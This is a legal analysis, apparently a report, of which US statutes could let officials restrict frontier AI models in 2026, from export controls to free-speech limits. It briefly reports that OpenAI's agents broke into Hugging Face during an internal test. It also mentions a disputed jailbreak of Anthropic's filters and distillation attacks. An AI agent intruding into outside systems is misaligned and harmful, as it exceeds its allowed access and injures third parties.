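Even if Lutnick had the right provisions, he could require a licence only for an export. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, wrote *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* the day before the first letter became public. He thought the legal framework was "facially plausible" and considered three things the government might be controlling, each of which would give the controls a different reach.

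| Controlled item | What would need a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Sending a copy abroad or giving a foreign employee access to one | Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights |
| Answers that contain controlled know-how | Giving those answers to foreigners | Most answers contain none |
| Use of the running model | Serving any foreign customer | Export law has not traditionally covered remote use of software |

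Export controls fit a model's weights best. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who can copy the weights has probably received controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that requiring a licence for such employees might shut out researchers needed to fix the problem. For customers, whether the controls apply depends on whether answering a prompt counts as transferring the model.

*Is answering a prompt a release?* Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, inspecting an item counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code. A customer of Fable 5 sees only the answers, which do not reveal the weights, the architecture or the code. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. For customers abroad, any transmission out of the country can be an export,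 but the company transmits only an answer and the model stays on its servers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

Lutnick evidently took the wider view that customers and their foreign employees needed a licence to use Mythos 5. His second letter removed the licence requirement for exporting it to them, which would otherwise have been pointless.

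The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, although engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with effort. Harvard Law Review argues that a model's answers likewise should not count as a release just because someone could use them to copy the model. If a court classed weights as object code, the result would be strange, because Anthropic could give a foreign engineer in San Francisco the whole file without a licence, while a foreign customer in the same city could not ask the model a question. However, the exclusion does not help customers abroad, and BIS's 2025 entry for weights treated them as technology rather than object code.

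A developer can copy someone else's model through distillation, by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this to its models, so it could hardly dismiss the danger. That danger could justify treating a systematic extraction campaign as a transfer of technology, which would support a letter about suspicious bulk users. It does not make every conversation an export of the model, because a lawyer who asks for help with a contract is not distilling anything.

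Rozenshtein's strongest argument is that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain instructions for building controlled hacking software. The customer receives those answers, so the argument does not depend on potential access to the model. Under BIS's *Part 734*, however, information that does not meet the definition of technology is outside the regulations, and that covers nearly everything people ask a chatbot for. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the models and did not identify any controlled items that their answers might help to build.

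Rozenshtein accepts that a total ban on foreign access would need the further justification that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest. The legal dispute then becomes the factual dispute about the jailbreak. Existing rules on hacking tools also make a total ban look disproportionate. Exporters can send even the control software for intrusion tools to most countries without applying for a licence, whereas Lutnick required a licence for a general assistant in every country.

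A Harvard Law Review essay argues that the exclusion for published software gave Anthropic a plausible way out of the controls, since it covers widely available software. This is the essay's weakest argument. Millions of people could use Fable 5, but none could download it or pass it on, and only selected partners could use Mythos 5. The models' answers are not published either, because each goes privately to one customer. Known vulnerabilities that a model repeats may be published information, but new exploit code is not.

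The two analyses agree more than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein finds good authority for controlling weights and some for controlling dangerous answers, but considers it far from clear that remote use is an export. Harvard Law Review also accepts that access to weights is probably a release. Commerce could have defended a letter that covered only weights, or one that listed the kinds of cyber know-how Anthropic must not send abroad. The order it issued instead treated remote use as an export, a reading both analyses consider doubtful.

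Harvard Law Review also considers whether another legal power would have worked better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, issued under the 1977 emergency powers act, already cover some cloud services. But that act protects trade in informational materials, such as publications and films, and has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on information technology was written to keep foreign products out, so it would have to be used for the opposite purpose.

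### Judicial review and the Legion suit

Section 4821 of Title 50 (official text on govinfo) exempts nearly everything Commerce does under the 2018 act from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies work. One exempted part requires public notice and comment on new rules, and the other lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. A plaintiff therefore could not have won under that law by showing that the jailbreak was trivial or that officials had ignored equally capable models.

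Challengers can still bring constitutional claims or argue that an agency acted entirely outside its powers. A better reading of the statute is not enough to win the second kind of claim. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited it to cases where an agency exceeds its powers and defies a specific prohibition in a law, and compared it to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. It is also unclear how far *Loper Bright* helps challengers, because that ruling interpreted the same procedural act from which export decisions are exempt.

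Commerce's letter may violate a specific prohibition. Harvard Law Review says the export regulations lack the emergency powers act's protection for informational materials. But Congress wrote the same protection into section 4817, which Lutnick cited. The Secretary may not use the relevant subsection to control technology covered by the emergency powers act's exemptions. For the prohibition to apply, a judge would have to accept that a model or its answers count as informational materials, which no court has decided. Commerce could also drop section 4817 and defend its letter under the military-intelligence regulation alone.

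Anthropic chose to negotiate, and the only known lawsuit over the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech. The company, based in San Jose, California, sells drafting and case-management software for lawyers that runs on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order applied to its own team. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It argued that using a model through the cloud is not a release under the statute or the regulations, and that the order restricted informational materials. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

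Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any ruling. Legion dropped the suit once it had access again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. Courts sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for a ruling, but a small company that has its software back has little reason to pay to continue the case. HSF Kramer, an international law firm, concluded that cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation. If other developers take that approach, judges may never decide whether Commerce had this power.

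### Voluntary review after June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models before release. HSF Kramer describes a voluntary review of up to 30 days, focused on cyber capabilities. Trump stated in the order that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Lutnick did not technically contradict this, because the disclaimer applies only to that section and he acted under export law. In practice, however, developers now had to decide whether to decline a voluntary review knowing that the government had just taken a competitor's model off the market.

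OpenAI was the first to face that choice. On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. He supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Axios reported that the administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, after a delay of about two weeks.

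Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export order, the GPT-5.6 delay and the secret framework amount to licensing without a statute. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have taken it, but objects to the missing safeguards. A licensing law would normally contain published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. The four House members had asked Lutnick which criteria would restore access and who would decide, and a developer preparing a launch under an unpublished framework has the same questions. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous releases, with protection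 against political favouritism.

The order also changed how companies and foreign governments prepare for future orders. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic revised its privacy policy to let it collect customers' citizenship and nationality. If it does, a future order could cut off foreign users without affecting Americans, which would remove much of the domestic pressure that helped to end this one. In Europe, politicians renewed their calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing that another government cannot switch off, and Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and the internet.

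Congress could settle whether remote use counts as an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use, although courts give limited weight to a bill that only one chamber has passed. The Senate had still not passed it when BIS issued its rule on foreign data centres in November. Even if the act becomes law, it would apply only to controlled technology, and BIS removed the entry for model weights in the same rule. To restrict a model like Fable 5, Commerce would still have to add it to the list or send its developer another letter.

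## Which older laws reach AI development inside the United States?

Suppose an American company trains a frontier model in Texas, keeps the weights there and sells access only to American citizens. Nothing crosses a border and no foreigner receives anything, so export law gives officials very little authority. To see the company's test results, delay the release or stop the training, they would need another law.

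### Gene-splicing in 1977 and 1986

Federal officials faced a similar question in the 1970s about recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genes from one organism into another. Biologists worried that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines, but these bound only institutions that took federal research money, so a company that funded its own experiments could ignore them.

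In March 1977, a federal interagency committee reported on whether existing statutes could cover gene-splicing research. Workplace safety law left out many state employees, which mattered because much of the research took place at state universities. The new Toxic Substances Control Act largely exempted small-scale research. The Public Health Service Act let officials prevent the spread of communicable disease, but they would have had to argue that all gene-splicing might cause it. The committee concluded that no existing law, or combination of laws, would clearly cover all the research, and it recommended a new one. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills over the next two years, but Congress passed none of them.

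In 1986 the White House nevertheless published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws and divided oversight among the Food and Drug Administration, the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency. The statutes had changed little since 1977, but the research now seemed less dangerous. Specialists had come to think that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to start an epidemic, and the NIH had been relaxing its guidelines since 1978. Products had also appeared, beginning with insulin from altered bacteria, which the Food and Drug Administration approved in 1982 under ordinary drug law. The 1977 committee had looked for a law that covered every experiment, while the officials of 1986 mostly needed laws that covered what companies wanted to sell or release into the environment.

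The old legal triggers still caused problems. The Department of Agriculture's authority depended on plant pests, and it covered most engineered crops because developers used a plant-infecting bacterium to insert the new genes. In 2011 the department accepted that it could not regulate a herbicide-resistant bluegrass from Scotts, because the company had used no plant pest to make it.

People who think existing law will suffice for AI can cite the 1986 decision to regulate biotechnology under existing laws. Drug and car regulators can deal with a medical chatbot or a self-driving car in much the same way. The precedent is weaker for frontier models. Product laws mostly apply when something goes on sale, but a model can cause harm before then, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Officials also relied on old laws for biotechnology after evidence had made the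 research look safer, while the incidents of 2026 have made AI development look more dangerous.

### The Defense Production Act

Officials have already used the Defense Production Act to monitor AI development at home. The Act applies when the President considers an action necessary for the "national defense", which now includes energy production, homeland security and the protection of physical and digital critical infrastructure. In nearly all the uses that *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) lists, the government wanted to increase the supply of something. Truman and Eisenhower expanded military industry, Ford sped up the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline, and Trump and Biden obtained ventilators and vaccines during the pandemic.

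President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from companies. The order told the Commerce Department to make developers report on their training of large models, their protection of the weights and their red-teaming results. Commerce was collecting reports by late January 2024. Officials had previously used section 705 mostly for one-off surveys of defence-related industries, and the last one on AI dated from 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

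Mehra argues that Biden's order went beyond the act. Section 705 covers information that officials need to administer the act or to study what American industry can supply for defence, while the order also addressed fraud, discrimination and job losses. The Institute for Law & AI finds the public arguments against the order legally dubious, though it accepts that permanent peacetime reporting was unusual. The government seems to have a good case for asking who holds a militarily useful model and how well they guard it, but a weaker one for requiring safety results with no link to military supply. No court ruled on the question, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

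Reporting requirements would not let officials hold back a release. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that compelling a company to hand over a model for vetting does not fit neatly under any provision of the Defense Production Act. Section 705 lets officials inspect "property", which gives them an argument for examining a model on the company's premises, but the power to inspect would not let them block its release.

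The allocation power in Title I comes closer. It lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. The Institute for Law & AI suggests officials could in theory reserve scarce AI chips for companies that meet safety conditions, or order other companies to prioritise different work, which would amount to licensing without a licensing statute. The clearest use of the allocation power since the Cold War came in April 2020, when the Trump administration restricted exports of scarce respirators, surgical masks and gloves. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot be met otherwise without serious disruption. Advanced chips might qualify as scarce, but a judge applying the major questions doctrine would probably ask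 why Congress had never mentioned AI safety.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could help companies that want to slow AI development. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. Rival laboratories could therefore agree on shared safety standards or a limit on the growth of training runs, but the section cannot bind a laboratory that refuses to join. According to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, the President used this section for munitions makers in June 2026.

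Congress last renewed the act for a fixed term in 2019, and most of it, including section 705 and the allocation power, was due to expire in September 2025. Section 708 has no expiry date, so its use in June 2026 doesn't show that the rest is still in force. The subsidy powers, which had the same deadline, are better evidence. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported new money for a gas pipeline that October, and the administration was also planning to fund fuel production. The main powers therefore appear to be in force again. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that Presidents of both parties have made the act a general tool of economic intervention. Rationing chips to control AI research would still require a much broader reading of the act than subsidising a pipeline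 does.

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies only when there is a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the transaction. Presidents have used it mostly for sanctions. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI invoked it for a planned rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models. The order relied on the national emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama declared in 2015.

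The same method could require a foreign developer to pass a safety evaluation before selling a model in the United States. It would do little to reach the company in Texas. If that company had a foreign investor or supplier, officials would have something to regulate, but only to the extent of that foreign interest. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling has also made judges less likely to read the act's verbs broadly.

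The act's protection for informational materials covers imports and exports in any format. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's first restrictions on TikTok, because the app carried users' videos. It is less clear whether the exemption covers model weights. A file that anyone can download looks more like a publication than a machine does, but people cannot read weights, and their main use is to make a computer do something. Treasury sanctions rules also generally protect only material that already exists at the time of the transaction. A published model would meet that condition, but an answer that a hosted model generates on request might not.

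Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 can apply even when no foreign party is involved. After proclaiming that a war or national emergency exists, the President may close or take over radio stations and any device that emits electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added the provision on devices in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers might navigate by American transmitters.

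Computer processors run at a few gigahertz and leak some radiation, so a determined lawyer could argue that a data centre is full of devices covered by section 606(c). The obstacle is the navigational test. An AI system can help a pilot plot a course, but Congress was writing about signals that aircraft could follow, and a server's stray emissions do not guide anyone for five miles. No President has used section 606(c) on devices, and Ball and Frazier dismiss both it and the 1977 act as a basis for vetting models. Section 606(c) could at most support a shutdown in a crisis, which is a poor way to supervise routine development.

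### The Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to entirely domestic research, including work done without government money, once someone files a patent application. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. Orders last up to a year, and officials can renew them indefinitely. Inventors can claim compensation for the loss an order causes, but those who break one can lose their patent rights and go to prison for up to two years.

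At the end of fiscal year 2022, 6,057 secrecy orders were in force, according to figures the Patent Office released to the Federation of American Scientists. Most were renewals. In 1978 the office issued a secrecy order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had applied to patent an encryption device. Officials withdrew it within months after he and his university protested publicly.

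Davida's case shows that the act can reach academic computer science, so an order on an efficient training method is legally possible. But developers could easily avoid one by not applying for a patent, which would leave the Patent Office with nothing to review. AI companies already keep many of their most valuable methods as trade secrets, and researchers who want others to use their work post papers online, often without applying for a patent. The act therefore works best on inventors who want exclusive rights to a device, and it gives the government no control over training or releasing a model.

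### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 covers domestic business practices and isn't limited to particular technologies. Section 5 forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

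The Federal Trade Commission has already used its authority over unfair or deceptive practices to make rules for a technology case by case. Since the 2000s it has sued companies for failing to protect customers' data, and most of them settled and agreed to specified security practices and outside audits. Several settlements required a company to delete models it had built with improperly collected data. The Institute for Law & AI thinks similar cases could press laboratories to adopt safety practices, because the Commission can act when injury is "likely" and need not wait for a disaster.

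That approach has limits. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the Commission's order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order demanded reasonable data security without saying what the company had to do. An order to develop AI safely would have the same defect, and regulators don't yet agree on the specific requirements that would fix it. What happened at Hugging Face is also awkward to describe as consumer injury, because the victim was a company. A deception case would be simpler, since the Commission could compare a laboratory's public statements about its testing with its internal records, as California is trying to do.

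Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission demand confidential information for an industry study without alleging any wrongdoing. The Commission used this power in 2024 to examine partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and again in 2025 to study companion chatbots. On 30 September 2026, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Commission was conducting an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Officials may learn more about domestic AI development through this inquiry than they now do under any other old statute, but the inquiry does not delay releases. To stop a practice, the Commission would have to bring a case and prove it.

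### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The hardest-fought test of older law in 2026 concerned procurement, the rules on what the government buys. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the department wanted terms allowing "all lawful uses".

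The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he said, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or indispensable.

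Hegseth never carried out the production threat, so no court has ruled on it. Title I lets officials put a government order ahead of a company's other customers and generally require the company to accept it. But the Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier refuse if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms and that a Claude retrained without restrictions was a different product. The government could have replied that it wanted the existing model and that a private contract cannot limit a wartime statute. Anthropic's case seems stronger against an order to retrain Claude than against one that only overrode the usage policy.

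On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. A few days later he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two similar statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
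|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation that Congress began drafting in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

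In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly disagreed about a contract. The evidence of danger was weak. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the day after the formal designation, the official who had written the risk assessment told Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

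The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under section 4713. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. He did not dispute Lin's reading of the other statute, but unlike her, he found that the department had acted because of the contract, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Henderson, dissenting, would have limited "manipulate" to hostile or deceptive acts like the ones listed beside it.

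Henderson's reading seems better than the majority's, which has no obvious stopping point, although the majority can point to Congress's choice of "any person" where the older law had "adversary". National Law Review notes that any supplier able to push a software update, or to cut off a customer who hasn't paid, could now count as a risk. The effect on AI is even stranger, because nearly every commercial developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and under this ruling that safety training can justify excluding the developer. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake, an approach that is in tension with *Loper Bright*.

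Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

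Even if the ruling stands, it covers only work for the department. A contractor may not use Claude to perform a defence contract, but Anthropic can still sell to everybody else. The Institute for Law & AI had suggested going further by putting AI safety conditions in all federal contracts and forbidding contractors to deal with developers who break them, and thought the courts would probably accept this. The government's concession about Hegseth's ban makes forbidding such dealings look riskier, although a published regulation under the general procurement statute would have a better legal basis than a social media post. Neither approach would affect a developer that takes no federal money and has no federal contractors as customers.

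### The bills before Congress

Ball and Frazier think the government can manage for now without compelling developers. Under their plan, developers would voluntarily let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine a new model two or three weeks before release. If the tests revealed a serious hacking threat, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could use its existing power to respond to a "significant incident" and help hospitals, local governments and others repair their systems. This would help potential victims prepare, but a company could still release the model whatever the tests found.

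Several members of Congress want the government to be able to block the deployment of AI systems. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid them to deploy a system unless they complied, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would apply according to how much computing the developer used in training, so it would cover the company in Texas, which none of the older laws was written to do.

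Members of Congress introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in 2026. The Center for American Progress regards both as early attempts to address the problems exposed by the June order against Anthropic. It wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict dangerous models, including open-weight ones, if officials disclose their actions and developers can challenge them in court. It also suggests letting Congress override the restrictions. Explicit authority from Congress would largely remove the major questions objection. The power would work much better on hosted models than on published weights, which nobody can take back.

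## Would free-speech law stop controls on AI?

Bills like these would give officials authority that the older statutes lack. Developers could still challenge the new law under the First Amendment, which bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. Judges are most hostile to a prior restraint, a government order or licence requirement that blocks speech before publication. They have already had to decide whether requiring a licence to publish software can be a prior restraint, because the United States once required one to post encryption code on the internet.

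### Encryption on the Munitions List

Encryption turns a message into text that only somebody with the right key can read. Until the end of 1996 the State Department kept most encryption software on the Munitions List, because foreign armies and terrorists could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether the release was an unlicensed export of a munition. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason, so no judge considered the question.

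Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption programs. Officials said the book needed no licence, but they classed a diskette containing the same code as a munition. Karn sued, and in March 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled against him. The judge assumed that the code was speech but reasoned that officials were controlling what it did on a computer, not any idea in it. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the rules had changed. In their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* from that stage, government lawyers still described Karn's aim as distributing the diskette worldwide without restriction. No appeals court ever ruled on his free-speech claim.

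Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials again allowed the printed textbook but required a licence for the programs. The trial judge sided with the government in 1998 because he thought most people export encryption code to transfer a function, not to communicate an idea. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed him. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that judges must also consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it. The case then went back to the trial judge. According to Junger's account in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, he settled to avoid risking the victory.

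The best-known plaintiff was Daniel Bernstein, who devised an encryption system called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, a common tool for checking data. Bernstein wanted to show that this distinction was absurd by building an encryption system from a hash function. His code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until somebody added a hash function. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper. It dropped the claim about the paper after he sued in 1995.

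In December 1996, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the State Department's licensing rule for encryption was an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton had already moved licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Bernstein's lawyers later described Commerce's new rules as following promptly on his victory, but the government answered in a 2002 brief, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, that Clinton had announced the transfer three weeks before Patel ruled. According to the same brief, Commerce kept largely the same licensing policy. Patel ruled against Commerce's rules too, in August 1997.

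In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the district court's ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for machines to run, and that cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a computer directly. Fletcher thought this argument would justify far too much regulation. Computers would soon obey spoken commands, she reasoned, and that should not let officials license speech. But she stressed that much software is not expressive.

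Judge Nelson, dissenting, regarded encryption code as a tool, closer to conduct than to speech, because most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret, not to discuss the code. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his academic work, but not that they were unconstitutional for everyone. His view fairly describes most software exports, but it is less convincing about Snuffle, which could not do anything until somebody completed it.

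### How Bernstein's case ended

The 1999 opinion is not a precedent, though people often cite it as if it had settled that code is speech. The day after the opinion, the Department of Justice (1999) announced that it was considering asking for a rehearing. On 30 September, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion in an order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999).

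The rehearing never took place, because on 14 January 2000 Commerce issued a rule that largely freed publicly available encryption source code from licensing. Bernstein's lawyer reported in *Bernstein case remanded to panel* (Cohn 2000) that the larger panel had returned the case to the original three judges. Both sides then advised those judges to send it back to Patel (EFF 2000), and the judges did so in April.

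According to the court record, the judges withdrew the opinion, and the lawsuit did not end until 2003. Mark and Scher, in their study of AI regulation, instead write that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it. They also say the panel denied protection to machine-readable object code, but the judges expressly left that question open, which weakens one of the main arguments about model weights.

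Bernstein filed a new complaint in 2002, arguing that even the relaxed rules were a prior restraint. Patel ended the case in 2003 without deciding that question. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* dates her ruling to 8 July and says he lacked standing, meaning he had not shown an injury a court could remedy. The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* gives the same reason but dates it 28 July. McCullagh (2003) reported for CNET News.com on 15 October that she had dismissed the suit that day after the government promised not to enforce parts of the rules. The July and October dates may refer to separate orders. On any of these accounts, the government kept its legal theory but gave up most of the control, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the theory or the control.

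### Files for printing guns

The same pattern recurred with guns. In 2012 Defense Distributed, a Texas group that promotes home-made firearms, posted files for 3D-printing plastic guns. The State Department warned in May 2013 that this might be an unlicensed export of technical data. The group took the files down, asked for a ruling and learned that some of them needed a licence. It sued in 2015.

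Judge Robert Pitman refused to block the rules while the case continued. He assumed that the files were speech but thought the rules were aimed at the spread of weapons, not at any message. A divided appeals court upheld his refusal in 2016 because releasing the files might do harm in the meantime and nobody could recall them afterwards. It did not decide whether the rules were constitutional. In June 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let the group publish.

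The litigation continued after that settlement, because states went to court to stop the release and Defense Distributed sued again. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023) explains how the second suit against the State Department became moot. In January 2020 the government moved control of the files to the Commerce Department, which was not a defendant, though another court held up the transfer until 2021. Judge Pitman then dismissed the claims for an injunction because the State Department no longer regulated the files at issue. The Commerce Department still does.

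### A ban on publication and a licence to publish

Courts test an outright ban on publication differently from a requirement to ask permission first. For a ban, they usually apply the standard from Justice Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, which requires the government to prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Only one other justice joined that opinion, and the Court's brief unsigned opinion said just that the government had not met its heavy burden. Judge Warren thought the government met Stewart's standard in *United States v. Progressive*, the hydrogen bomb case. In Bernstein's case, the government did not argue that it could meet the standard.

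The test for licensing comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors. Officials must decide within a short, fixed period, and an applicant they refuse must be able to get a prompt court ruling. The censor must also go to court to justify the refusal, though judges disagree about whether this last condition applies to every kind of licence. Other cases require clear criteria, because an official with unlimited discretion can punish speakers he dislikes without admitting it. Permits that don't depend on what people say, such as those for large gatherings in a park, need clear criteria but not the full *Freedman* procedure.

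Commerce's encryption rules failed on every point the 1999 panel considered. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred an application to the President, and courts could not review the decision.

A law that restricts speech needs an adequate purpose as well as good procedure. If it restricts speech because of the subject, it faces strict scrutiny, and the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a law substantially related to it. Mark and Scher point out that courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, so preventing an AI catastrophe should qualify easily.

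### Research papers and training code

A paper on a cheaper way to train models has the strongest First Amendment protection. Fletcher wrote that stopping the flow of scientific ideas, as opposed to encryption products, would strike at the centre of the First Amendment. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying private AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which the government could defend only with hard evidence of danger, and in 2025 they thought no such evidence existed. The intrusion at Hugging Face has since shown that models can do real harm, but it is weak evidence that a particular paper would surely cause immediate damage, because somebody would first have to gather data, obtain chips, train a model and misuse it.

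Controls would be more likely to survive a free-speech challenge if they applied only to researchers who had agreed to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication. The government could rely on that ruling to defend controls limited to laboratories that accept classified information or contracts on those terms. Such controls would not cover a university group working from public papers.

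Private conversations with foreign colleagues are easier to regulate than published papers, but the Constitution still applies. The 1999 panel held that a speaker doesn't lose protection because the audience is foreign. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the same court accepted export controls on technical data for listed weapons. If the data also had peaceful uses, however, the controls applied only when the exporter knew or had reason to know of the forbidden use. An export-control entry for general AI training methods would lack that connection to a weapon.

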